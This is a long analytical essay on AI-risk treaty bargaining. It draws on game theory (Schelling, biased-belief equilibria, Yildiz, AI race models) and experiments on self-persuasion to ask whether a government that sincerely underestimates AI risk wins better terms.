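A government that can't easily choose its beliefs can still choose its delegates. Schelling pointed out that a player who would gain by being irrational may gain just as much by choosing an irrational agent. In one of his numerical examples, a player who decides for himself gets 1. If he irrevocably hands the decision to an agent with different preferences, he keeps 3 even after paying the agent's share. A reasonable agent can also help. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

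Strategic delegation avoids several of the problems with self-deception. The appointment is public, and the delegate may have years of sceptical articles as evidence of their views. The rest of the government can keep its own estimate of the risk and use it to decide how much to spend on safety. Delegation loses most of the persuasion effect but keeps the commitment effect.

This arrangement works only if the president cannot easily replace or overrule the delegate. Otherwise, the worried side will take its case to the president, much as the house seller would approach the third party to the bet. Making the delegate harder to overrule strengthens the commitment, but also makes it more likely that the delegate will reject a deal the president wants. Governments may unintentionally weaken their position by appointing a diplomat whose career depends on a signed treaty instead of a sceptic. Schelling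 observed that agents who are rewarded more for reaching an agreement than for its terms are likely to settle for less.

Voters can use the same tactic. Suppose the public in both countries puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%. If both elect leaders who share that estimate, the countries might split the cost evenly, at 50 units each. If one country instead elects a leader who believes the chance is 3%, the other must carry between 70 and 80 units. If they settled on the midpoint of 75, the first country would carry only 25. Economists have modelled this incentive in environmental treaties, where voters may elect a leader less green than they are so that other countries will do more.

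The gain disappears if both countries try it. Two leaders who put the risk at 3% will accept at most 60 units between them, so they won't agree on a limit, and each country will lose 80 by the voters' estimate. If both leaders put the risk at 5%, each will accept up to 50, and an even split is the only deal left. The voters then get the same deal as if they had elected leaders who agreed with them, but it would now fail if either leader were slightly more sceptical.

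### Refusing to learn

A negotiator can choose to stay ignorant more easily than they can choose what to believe. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter in a society where certain words make an offer final. A person known to be out of reach has an advantage. The other's letter can't arrive in time to stop them from making their own final offer, so the other person has to be cautious.

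In June 2026, DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, applied similar reasoning to future AI systems that can make binding commitments to one another. Before bargaining, each system can commit to a procedure, prepare, or open and close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to. For example, suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining procedure but can't yet prove that she will follow it. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand, hoping that she will see it and adjust. By closing the channel, she can try to show him that his demand won't influence her. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this is risky because Bob might do the same.

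The same reasoning applies to two states that both put the risk at 8%. If the first state is sure that the second will study its position before replying, it can announce that it will carry only 25 units. The second will then agree to carry 75, since that is still better than losing 80. If the first knows that the second will fix its own position without looking, an offer of 25 may well end in no deal, and 50 is safer. Looking first therefore protects the second state from impasse but makes a tougher demand more likely.

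A ministry that refuses to test its own models can still know what the worried side wants, but it avoids learning anything that might raise its own estimate of the risk, and with it the share of the cost it would accept. The refusal can be visible if inspectors can see that no testing programme exists, but it is easy to reverse because a minister can order tests at any time. The worried side can also run its own tests and publish the results. Nor does avoiding tests guarantee a low estimate, since a cautious government might put the risk higher because it knew it had not looked. Experiments on chosen ignorance can test whether people actually use ignorance this way.

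### When both sides bind themselves

If both people in Schelling's society post conflicting final offers on the same day, there is no sale, though either offer would have won if the other person had waited. Game theorists study a related case, called a biased-belief equilibrium, in which each side's distorted belief is its best response to the other's.

Even a commitment that the other side knows about can end badly. In another of Parfit's stories, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out threats, which lets him force the other to work for him. The other escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. Both die because neither can give way.

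Schelling thought the danger of stalemate would make people reluctant to bind themselves. He also saw that once two sides have made incompatible commitments, both want to undo them but disagree about how, because each solution favours one side. A negotiator can help by finding an interpretation of the other side's pledge that allows a moderate concession. The AI systems in DiGiovanni's model might avoid incompatible commitments by making their commitments conditional. For instance, one system could demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

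These remedies work poorly for sincere beliefs. The danger of stalemate does not deter self-deceived officials, because they do not know they are gambling. Nor can anyone make a belief conditional on the other side holding a different one. If the two delegations put the risk at 3% and 4%, they will accept at most 70 units between them, and the talks will fail. On these figures, the same happens whenever the two estimates add up to less than 10%. Negotiators trapped by their own public pledges know that they have lost something and will look for a way out, but two sceptics will think they were right to refuse a burdensome limit, even if the true risk is above 5% and a deal would have left both countries better off.

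## What formal models say about bargaining with a low estimate of risk

Schelling's argument explains why a sincere sceptic might win better terms, but not how much better. Calculating that requires a rule for where in the bargaining range the two sides will settle. Economists often assume that they split the gain from agreement equally. Under this rule, simple arithmetic shows how much a low estimate of AI risk improves a side's terms, and how low the estimate can go before the talks fail.

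### A worked example

In an illustrative example, two states would each lose 100 units in an AI catastrophe. A joint limit would remove the danger, but each state would lose 4 units by accepting it. State A puts the chance of the catastrophe at *pA*, and State B puts it at *pB*. Each knows the other's estimate but does not change its own in response. Either state can offer the other money, market access or anything else of value to accept the limit.

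Without a payment, A expects to gain 100*pA* − 4 from the limit, and B expects to gain 100*pB* − 4. A concession *t* from B to A raises A's gain and lowers B's by the same amount. The two gains are equal when

*t* = 100(*pB* − *pA*)/2

so B pays half the difference between the losses that the two states expect. The payment only moves value from one to the other, so their combined gain is always 100(*pA* + *pB*) − 8. A deal therefore exists only if 100(*pA* + *pB*) is at least 8, which means that the two estimates must add up to at least 8%.

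If both states put the chance at 10%, neither pays the other, and each gains 6. Suppose instead that A sincerely puts it at 2%, while B still puts it at 10%. To A, the limit costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of only 2, so A will refuse unless B pays. Under the formula, B pays 4, and each side then expects to gain 2. If the chance really is 10%, A's mistake means that A gains 10 and B gains 2, instead of 6 each.

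The concession depends only on the gap between the estimates, so B concedes the same 4 units when A is right and B is mistaken. If the true chance is 2%, A gains 2 and B loses 6, and the two states together spend 8 units to prevent expected losses of 4.

If B puts the chance at 10%, A's scepticism can't prevent a deal. Even if A saw no danger at all, B would value the limit at 10, which is more than the 8 it costs both states together, and would pay A 5. Scepticism is riskier for A when B is less worried. If B puts the chance at 7%, A gains half a unit for each percentage point its own estimate falls, but there is no deal once that estimate drops below 1%. There is also no deal if both states put the chance at 3%, and if the true chance is 10%, each misses out on the 6 units it could have gained.

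The equal split is an assumption. A more patient state might take more than half the gain, but this would not change whether a deal exists. The assumption that B knows A's estimate matters more. If A only pretended to have a low estimate and B believed it, A would get the same 4 units and keep an accurate view of the danger. Sincerely holding the low estimate therefore helps A only if B would detect the pretence.

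### How persuading the other side lowers the price

The example so far shows only the commitment effect, because B's estimate of the risk never changes. Suppose A's evident sincerity makes B wonder whether A knows something B doesn't, and B lowers its estimate from 10% to 8%. The concession then falls from 4 to 3. If B's estimate falls to 6%, the concession is 2 and a deal is only just possible, and below 6% there is no deal.

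| A's estimate | B's estimate | Concession to A | A's gain at a true chance of 10% | B's gain at a true chance of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2% | 10% | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 2% | 8% | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2% | 6% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2% | 5% | no deal | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 3% | no deal | 0 | 0 |

More generally, suppose both states start at 10%, A's estimate falls by *x* percentage points, and B's falls by a fraction *k* of that amount. The concession is *x*(1 − *k*)/2. If B ignores A's opinion, *k* is zero and A receives half a unit for each point. If B adopts A's opinion completely, *k* is 1 and A receives nothing however sceptical it becomes, and there is no deal once both estimates fall below 4%.

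A sceptic that wants payment for accepting a limit should therefore want B to believe that A is sincere but give A's opinion no weight. It would gain even more if B became more frightened. A sceptic that wants no limit will instead try to get B's estimate below 6%. Domestic politics could easily mix these aims. An industry ministry might want no limit while the foreign ministry wants to be paid well for accepting one, and a delegate who argues the sceptical case persuasively would be serving the industry ministry.

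### What the belief costs outside the talks

A keeps all 4 units it wins only if its low estimate does no harm elsewhere. As Pinker's faulty thermometer illustrates, other decisions depend on the same belief. Suppose A also faces a second AI danger, not covered by the limit, that would make it lose another 100 units. A domestic safety programme would halve the chance of this for 3 units. If A put the chance at 10%, it would expect the programme to save 5 units and would adopt it. At 2%, it would expect to save only 1 unit and would decline. If the true chance is 10%, A loses 2 units on average by declining.

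A sceptic also has less reason to keep its word. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an agreement that AI chips help to enforce by proving or restricting what their owners compute. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one state cheats and the other finds out, both race. Winning that race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state does better to comply if

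*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1

where *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the state that cheats first would win a race that did not. Aarne and Petrie give both states the same estimates, but each state would presumably apply the inequality with its own. If *U* is 1.5, a state that puts *d* at 10% will comply unless cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. For a state that puts *d* at 2%, the figure is 68%. Inspectors who find violations quickly can keep *w* close to 50%, and then neither state cheats. With slower inspectors and a *w* of 70%, only the sceptic does. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the two figures fall to 56% and 51%, which leaves the sceptic almost no reason to comply even when inspectors are quick.

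The model crudely treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit makes cheating look less tempting than it would be. They also suggest that a state that is behind could offer the leader concessions (*t* in the worked example) to bring it into an agreement. But a concession doesn't change what the sceptic believes. If B gave A all 4 units on the day of signing, A would expect to gain by leaving the next day, since under the limit it would still lose 4 units and avoid an expected loss of only 2.

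If A's half-hearted compliance left a 3% chance of the catastrophe that the limit was meant to prevent, each state would lose 3 units. A also lost 2 by declining the safety programme, so its total loss of 5 would exceed the 4 it won in the talks. On these figures, A would have done better to believe the truth and split the gain evenly. Smaller losses outside the talks would reverse the result, so the example can't settle whether self-deception is an advantage overall, but it shows that those losses must be counted along with the concession.

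### Why distorted beliefs can last

Experience should correct a belief that harms its holder, but it may reinforce a distorted belief that leads others to treat the holder better. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) sets out when this can happen. In the model, each player has a bias, which is a rule that turns what the opponent does into what the player believes the opponent does. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given their distorted belief, and neither could do better with a different bias, given the other's bias.

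Their simplest example is a market with two firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms see the market accurately, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Suppose the first firm is convinced, whatever the evidence, that its rival will produce nothing. It then produces 1/2, as a monopolist would. The rival sees this and does best by cutting its own output to 1/4. The first firm now earns 1/8, more than before, and the rival earns 1/16.

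Heller and Winter call the first firm's owner "strategically stubborn". The stubborn player can't improve on this result, because no other belief would make the rival retreat in a way that helps the stubborn player more. The rival can't improve on it either, because the stubborn player won't react to anything the rival does. Heller and Winter prove that every game in the broad class they study has an equilibrium of this type, with one stubborn player and one realistic one. If both firms were stubborn, each would produce 1/2, the price would fall to zero and neither would earn anything. Either would then gain by becoming realistic, so two stubborn players are not in equilibrium.

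The stubborn firm is wrong about what its rival will do, whereas a sceptic about AI risk is wrong, if at all, about a fact that affects both sides. The difference matters most when a player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. Heller and Winter show that biased players then reach an outcome they could also have reached with accurate beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays loyal, so beliefs about the other's loyalty don't affect the choice. If racing to build advanced AI were dominant, a false belief about a rival's intentions would make no difference, but a false belief about the danger still could, because it changes how good racing looks and so may determine whether racing is dominant.

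Optimism about a rival favours the more optimistic firm in the market above, where firms set quantities, but not in one where two firms set prices. There, a firm that expects its rival to charge more will raise its own price, and the rival follows. Both earn more than they would with accurate beliefs, but the more optimistic firm earns less than the other. In AI talks, the equivalent question is whether restraint by one state encourages the other to show restraint or to take advantage.

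Heller and Winter think that governments can have strategic biases too. Their examples include the Bush administration's unsubstantiated confidence that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, though they acknowledge other interpretations. They also explain that people can make a bias visible, for instance by reading partisan newspapers or consulting biased experts. A ministry that takes advice only from AI optimists would both form its belief and show it to others.

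A low estimate of AI risk fits more naturally into the model that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) present in *What to maximize if you must*, because the distortion there concerns what a player stands to gain or lose. They examine whether people who misjudge their own payoffs lose out over time to people who judge them correctly, and find that in almost every game, and for almost every type of distortion, some distortion helps.

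This is because a player who is already making the best choice loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, but the opponent's reaction to the change can affect the player's payoff a good deal. Suppose one firm in the two-firm market overestimates what customers will pay by a tenth. If its rival did not react, the firm's earnings would fall from 0.111 to 0.109. Because the rival cuts its output, they rise to 0.120. The gain is largest when the firm overestimates by a quarter and disappears when it overestimates by half. Beyond that, the firm earns less than a realistic one would.

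The theorem is less helpful to the sceptic than it sounds. It implies that some distortion is beneficial, but depending on the game, that distortion might be pessimism. It also assumes that people can adjust their choices by small amounts. Heifetz and colleagues point out that a slight distortion may change nothing when the options are few and distinct. The size of a concession can vary smoothly, so a slightly lower estimate of AI risk should bring a slightly larger concession. The same small change would usually have no effect on a choice between racing and pausing, because that choice can't be adjusted by small amounts.

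Whether a distortion survives also depends on whether others can see it. Heifetz and colleagues show in one example that distortions survive when players observe each other imperfectly, but they cite several other models in which undistorted judgement prevails when players cannot observe each other at all. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models the ability to conceal, feign and detect preferences as evolving together with the preferences. It also cites a result by the economist Ellingsen, in which aggressive bargainers survive in a game where two people each demand a share of a sum.

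In these theories, successful players multiply or find imitators over many rounds. But states seldom negotiate about AI limits, and the worst outcome would end the process. Experience could even reinforce a mistake that destroys the deal. In the worked example, two states refuse the limit because both put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. If the true chance is 10%, no catastrophe occurs nine times out of ten, and both governments can then believe they were right to save the 4 units.

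### Why optimistic negotiators wait

In all these models the players' biases stay fixed, but talks on AI would last for years, and evidence would arrive during them. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has studied negotiators who disagree and expect to learn. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, explains that in talks with more than two rounds, two people who will never change their minds have nothing to wait for. An older theory held that optimism alone causes delay, since no offer today can satisfy two people who both expect a large share tomorrow, but he explains that this reasoning works only if the talks have just two rounds.

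In Yildiz's model, two players bargain over a dollar that loses a little value each round. Chance decides who makes each offer. Making offers is an advantage, so a player's probability of making them represents their bargaining power. The players are optimistic if their estimates of their own probabilities add up to more than 100%. Both see who makes each offer and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

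Suppose one player puts their own chance at 50%, the other puts theirs at 75%, and the dollar loses 1% of its value per round. If each is as sure of their estimate as they would be after watching 40 rounds, they agree at once. If they are only as sure as four rounds would justify, then in the same model they refuse every offer until the sixth round, when the dollar has lost about 5% of its value. Each waits because they expect the next few rounds to prove them right and persuade the other to accept their terms. They agree once further rounds would no longer change the other's mind much, even though their estimates of their own chances still add up to 111%.

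In AI talks, a sceptic's low estimate of risk is a belief about what will happen without a deal. Yildiz argues that the model's insights extend easily to this type of optimism. An open-minded sceptic may expect the next generation of AI systems to arrive without trouble and reassure the worried side, while the worried side may expect an incident that will make the sceptic take the risk more seriously. Both then have a reason to delay signing, and both are exposed to the risk while they wait.

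When a sceptic clearly will not change their mind, the worried side loses its reason to wait. This again favours the self-deceived negotiator over the honest one, provided that a deal is possible. The players in Yildiz's model always have a dollar to divide, but if both sides firmly hold low estimates of AI risk, they may have nothing to divide.

Deadlines and elections can prolong the wait for an agreement. In a later review, *Bargaining with Optimism* (2011), Yildiz reports that optimistic players facing a near deadline hold out until the last period before it. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz find that optimistic players also tend to stall before an election, when each side can hope for a result that strengthens its position for years. A state that expects the other side to have a friendlier government next year may therefore refuse terms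 it would accept just after the vote.

### A low estimate in an AI race

If talks fail, the two states race, so the value of a low estimate also depends on how the race works. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races moves faster but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which harms both states. Winning safely is worth 1, and the most important quantity is *C*, the harm from losing control relative to that prize.

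Both states race when *C* is small, and both pause whatever the other does when it is large. In between, each prefers to pause if the other does but will race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the middle range runs from about 1.6 to 8.9 by their formulas. A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about whether anyone can build the technology, lowers both ends of this range and makes a pause easier to sustain.

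Although Roussel and colleagues say that states act on the cost they perceive, they give both states the same cost, *C*, in their model and leave differing beliefs to future work. Their formulas can still be used to work out what happens when one state underestimates the cost. Suppose the cost is really 3 and both states know it. They can sustain a pause, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If A comes to believe that the cost is only 1, A will race even if B pauses, and B will then race too. At the true cost, each state's expected payoff is then slightly below zero. A's belief gives it no advantage and lowers both states' expected payoffs by more than half a unit.

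A gets nothing in this version because B has no way to pay it. Suppose instead that the states could sign an enforceable agreement to pause that includes a payment. A thinks the cost is 1, so it expects 0.275 from a mutual race and 0.5 from a mutual pause, and values the pause at 0.225. B knows the cost is 3 and values the pause at 0.525. If they split the gain equally, B pays A 0.15, which is again half the difference between their valuations. The payment also makes A willing to comply, as long as B pays only while A keeps pausing, because A would then expect 0.65, compared with 0.57 from racing while B pauses. A low estimate can therefore win a concession in an AI race, but only if the states can bargain and can check that both have paused.

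Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race that has already started. Two players can each deploy an advanced system, and the first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, most or all of which goes to the first player. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses *D*. Because a player who holds back suffers the same disaster if the rival's system fails, the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for going first and going second, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. If the winner takes everything, each player will deploy as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π.

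For example, if *I* is 10, π is 90% and *D* is 1,000, a player will deploy once the system is worth about 11, but should wait until it is worth about 122 if it counts the expected damage to itself. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A sceptic who put *D* at 200 would think the region ended at 33, but would still deploy at 11. The lower estimate of damage gives the sceptic no advantage here, because it changes neither what the sceptic does nor how the rival responds. A lower estimate of the probability of disaster has a small effect, since with π at 97% the sceptic would deploy at 10.3.

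The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy, so holding back doesn't make a player any safer. If both states obeyed a limit, that assumption would fail and the size of the disaster would matter again, as in the worked example. Tan draws a similar contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and cooperation can be stable if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of moving first. A sceptic's low estimate of risk therefore helps most in bargaining early on, while the worried side can still secure a deal by making concessions.

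The disaster also fails to cancel out if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. That player expects going first to lower the chance of disaster. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium", which equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If B thinks its own system is 92% likely to be safe and A's 90%, and puts *D* at 1,000, the premium is 20, twice the cost of deploying. B would go first even if its system had no economic value. With *D* at 200, the premium would be only 4, so the more a player fears disaster, the sooner it deploys. A's scepticism could strengthen B's incentive to deploy first if B concludes that A takes the danger too lightly to test its systems properly, and so trusts them less.

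## Experiments on whether believing a claim makes a person more persuasive

When two states bargain over an AI limit, the concession a sceptic wins depends partly on *k*, the fraction of the sceptic's change of mind that the other side adopts. Nobody has measured *k* for AI risk, but psychologists and economists have measured something like it for other subjects. Their experiments test whether wanting to persuade others changes what people believe, and whether the changed belief then persuades listeners. Both must happen for self-deception to make people more persuasive.

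### Whether wanting to persuade changes what people believe

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and ranked each of them within a group of four. Half of them, the contestants, learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" face to face that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they had come in the top two of their group. To keep the estimates honest, the experimenters asked how likely a lottery would have to be to win before each person preferred it to a bet on their own result, and paid them accordingly.

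On average, the contestants put their chance of coming in the top two at 62.0%, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. Half of the participants come in the top two, so accurate answers would have averaged about 50%. Both groups were therefore overconfident. The others overestimated their chance by about 8 points, and the prospect of persuading someone added about 4 more.

This first result is fragile. A difference that large would arise by chance 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. It is no longer statistically significant if one person is left out of the comparison group, although this raises the group's average by only 0.4 points. That person had put their own chance of finishing in the top two at only 5%. Schwardmann and van der Weele were reluctant to drop the answer because the person really had finished outside the top two, and the theory predicts that such realism will be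 rarer among people with someone to persuade. Their follow-up experiment was more reassuring. Among 400 new participants, those who expected to persuade someone averaged 60.8% and the rest 54.4%, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) studied how people acquire this extra confidence. They asked participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, 30 general-knowledge questions. Half of the participants wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their own score, with a reward for accuracy. The other half made this estimate before they knew they would write an essay. Soldà and colleagues also varied the feedback. Some participants received none, some learned whether they had answered ten preselected questions correctly, and some chose which ten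 answers to check.

People who had to write a persuasive essay first overestimated their scores more. When they could choose their own feedback, they also tended to make choices that brought them good news. A ministry that decides which safety evaluations to read can choose its feedback in the same way. The effect on confidence was small, about two-thirds of one question. The people who wrote first gave their estimates after finishing the essay, so the writing itself may have convinced them.

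The experiment in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) concerned people's opinions of a stranger. In this respect it is closer to a negotiation over AI than experiments on people's opinions of their own talents. According to *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025), participants watched short videos of a person doing good, neutral and bad things, such as helping someone in distress, making lunch or stealing money. They then wrote a text arguing that the person was likeable or dislikeable, and earned more if readers found it persuasive. Participants gathered less information and favoured whatever supported the side they had to argue, and their private opinions shifted towards that side.

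### Debaters who argue a side chosen at random

Diplomats have more practice at arguing than the average experimental subject, and they care more about the result. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) therefore ran the study in *Self-Persuasion* at four international debating tournaments, where 473 debaters from 58 countries argued 19 motions on topics such as geoengineering and the regulation of technology companies. Because the tournaments assign sides at random, any difference in belief between the two sides after the 15 minutes of preparation must come from the assignment.

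Just before speaking, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would have helped one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. The debaters also estimated the chance that one side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

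At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on the strength of the case. At that stage, they barely differed in how they divided money between two charities.

An hour of debate didn't bring the sides together. The gap in their factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, and in the online tournaments, which measured confidence both before and after, the gap in confidence rose from 6.9 points to 7.9. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The debaters had evidently been listening, because they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8. The gap in factual beliefs between debaters with different political leanings did shrink, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and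 colleagues suggest that this was because many debaters had just argued against their own politics, whereas every debater had defended their assigned side. Delegations with fixed instructions also defend an assigned side, so an exchange of arguments about AI risk may leave their estimates as far apart as before.

The debaters seem to have believed what they reported. In the online tournaments, the prize for an accurate answer was either €5 or €50. Someone merely being loyal to their side should have answered more honestly for €50, yet the gap between the two sides' factual answers was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The evidence on confidence is less clear, because the gap fell from 9.0 points to 5.0 and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the larger prize caused the drop.

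Averaged over the three measures, the effect among debaters was about 21% of the average in seven laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. This percentage understates the effect because the laboratory average includes some very large effects from mock trials and financial advice, and the debaters' average includes the charity measure, on which they hardly differed. Standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much people's answers normally vary, give a fairer comparison. The debaters moved apart by 0.26 standard deviations on the facts and 0.23 on confidence, compared with 0.31 in the two Munich experiments combined and 0.11 in Soldà and colleagues' online study.

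Experience reduced only the bias about the facts. The gap was about 4 points for debaters with more than the median years of experience and 10 for the rest, but both groups were equally biased about the strength of their case. A veteran diplomat may likewise remember the test results accurately and still overrate the argument based on them.

When the online debaters answered the factual questions again on the second day, 80% of the post-debate gap remained. An envoy who starts out pretending to be sceptical may therefore become sincerely sceptical by doing the job, although no experiment has followed anyone for the months or years that treaty talks last.

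The worried side's delegates would presumably persuade themselves too. The tournament judges, who knew the motions but had no side to argue, gave factual estimates roughly midway between those of the two teams, which suggests that both teams had moved by similar amounts. Self-persuasion on both sides would improve the sceptic's terms even if the sceptic convinced nobody else. In the worked example, State A put the risk at 2%, State B put it at 10%, and B conceded 4 units. If arguing moved A to 1% and B to 11%, their estimates would still add up to 12%, so a deal would remain possible, but B would concede 5 units.

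### Whether the change is self-deception

Von Hippel and Trivers would say that the debaters came to believe their case because believing it would help them argue it. A simpler explanation is that people who spend 15 minutes thinking of arguments for one side then know more arguments for that side, and don't allow for this when they judge the question. On average, the debaters listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap on the facts and 44% of the gap in confidence. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiment whether the debaters' belief was a useful self-deception or a by-product of preparing to speak.

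Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, called the self-deception account popular but untested, and designed an experiment to test it. They paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If people who summarise a case come to believe it as much as people who argue it, the wish to persuade does not explain why they believe it. The title of the published article gives their conclusion, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (Zhang and Rand, 2025).

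This weakens the debates and the essay experiments as support for the evolutionary theory. It weakens the Munich result less, because the contestants there stated their beliefs just after learning about the interviews. They had written nothing, though some may have begun rehearsing in their heads. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other motives, including avoiding guilt about lying and appearing consistent to the experimenter. They found no evidence for these and some suggestive evidence that people wanted to be more persuasive.

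Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra describe an experiment by Lu and Chang which hints that self-deception for an audience may not last. Chinese students had to deceive either an equal or someone of higher status, such as a teacher, about items they had studied. Students who faced the higher-status person remembered fewer of the items then than they did later, when alone. A delegate whose memory worked this way might argue sincerely during the talks and remember the inconvenient test results afterwards. But one memory task with students is weak evidence, especially because people who are trying to deceive someone have an obvious reason to withhold answers.

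A delegate's belief is sincere whether it came from a motive to believe it or from one-sided briefing papers, but the source matters to anyone trying to change the delegate's mind. Someone who has read only one side should be open to correction by the other. However, the debaters hardly changed their views after hearing an hour of the other side's best arguments.

### Whether listeners find believers more convincing

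Confident people may be persuasive for reasons unrelated to their confidence, such as charm or good looks, so an experimenter has to vary confidence at random to isolate its effect. Schwardmann and van der Weele did this by showing each contestant a coloured ball before the interviews. Contestants who had finished in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball and a 25% chance of seeing a red one. For everyone else, the chances were reversed. The contestants knew these odds, so a black ball made them more confident and a red ball made them less confident. Comparing contestants who had the same result but saw different balls shows the effect of confidence by itself.

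The people who had heard nothing about the interviews then acted as employers. Each contestant stated in one sentence the probability that they had finished in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture. The employers then estimated this probability themselves, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning €10.

Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The interval is wide partly because there were only 96 contestants, each of whom met four employers. Among contestants who stated the same number, an extra point of private confidence still raised the estimate by 0.29 points, so something in their voice or manner must have revealed it. Every contestant had a reason to look confident, but those with private doubts did not fully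 manage it. This is the best experimental support for the idea that sincere belief shows in ways that pretenders struggle to copy.

The gain from self-deception itself would be modest. Expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by about 4 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. If listeners move 0.32 points for each point of speaker confidence, that would move a listener by 1 to 2 points. This also assumes that confidence from self-deception affects listeners in the same way as confidence from a coloured ball, which nobody tested.

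Suppose, for illustration, that *k* were also 0.32 in the AI talks. If A's estimate fell from 10% to 2%, B's would fall from 10% to about 7.4%, and B would concede 2.7 units instead of the 4 it would have conceded if it had ignored A's opinion. If *k* were 0.57, the top of the confidence interval, B's estimate would fall to about 5.4%. The two estimates would then add up to less than 8%, so there would be no deal.

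A foreign ministry would presumably watch a speaker more carefully than a student does. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to allow for this in a third of their sessions, where employers first took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. These employers appeared to ignore the contestants' confidence and recognise those who had done well. But the method depends on some contestants seeing a misleading ball, and very few in these sessions did because of a fault in the randomisation. Nearly all the strong performers received good news and nearly all the weak ones bad news, so confidence and ability rose and fell together, and it is impossible to tell from the data which one the employers were responding to. The apparent result would be odd in any case, since the tutorial taught people to spot lies, not intelligence. It therefore remains unknown whether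 trained listeners would cancel the advantage.

In the written experiments, people who believed their case were also more persuasive. Smith and colleagues found this for participants who had convinced themselves, and Soldà and colleagues found it for confident essay writers. Readers could not see or hear the writers, so the advantage must have come from the text. This gives some support to the claim about diplomacy, which relies heavily on written statements. But someone who has collected only favourable evidence has better material for a one-sided essay whether or not they believe it, and someone only pretending to be a sceptic could collect the same material with a good research staff.

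The debating tournaments offer a check because judges scored every speaker. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to fit the side they later drew received slightly higher scores. The relationship was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level, and Schwardmann and colleagues call it only indicative. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Schwardmann still considers it an open question whether greater confidence in a position helps to persuade others. A judge can also give a speech a high score without changing their mind about the motion.

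Even if the relationship is real, self-deception can't explain the part that comes from the debaters' earliest beliefs, because they reported those beliefs before they knew which side they would argue. That part is better evidence for appointing envoys who already think the risk is low than for encouraging worried envoys to convince themselves that it is.

### Listeners who know that the speaker has an interest

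A delegation worried about AI risk might lower its guard on hearing that AI is safe, because almost everyone would welcome that news. Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, tested a similar idea with flattery. Participants took an intelligence test and then played a game in pairs. One player, the sender, learned the other's rank on the test and sent them a message about it. The receiver then guessed their own rank and earned more if the guess was accurate. In one version, both players knew that the sender earned most if the receiver guessed high. In a comparison condition, the message was about a random number instead of the receiver's intelligence.

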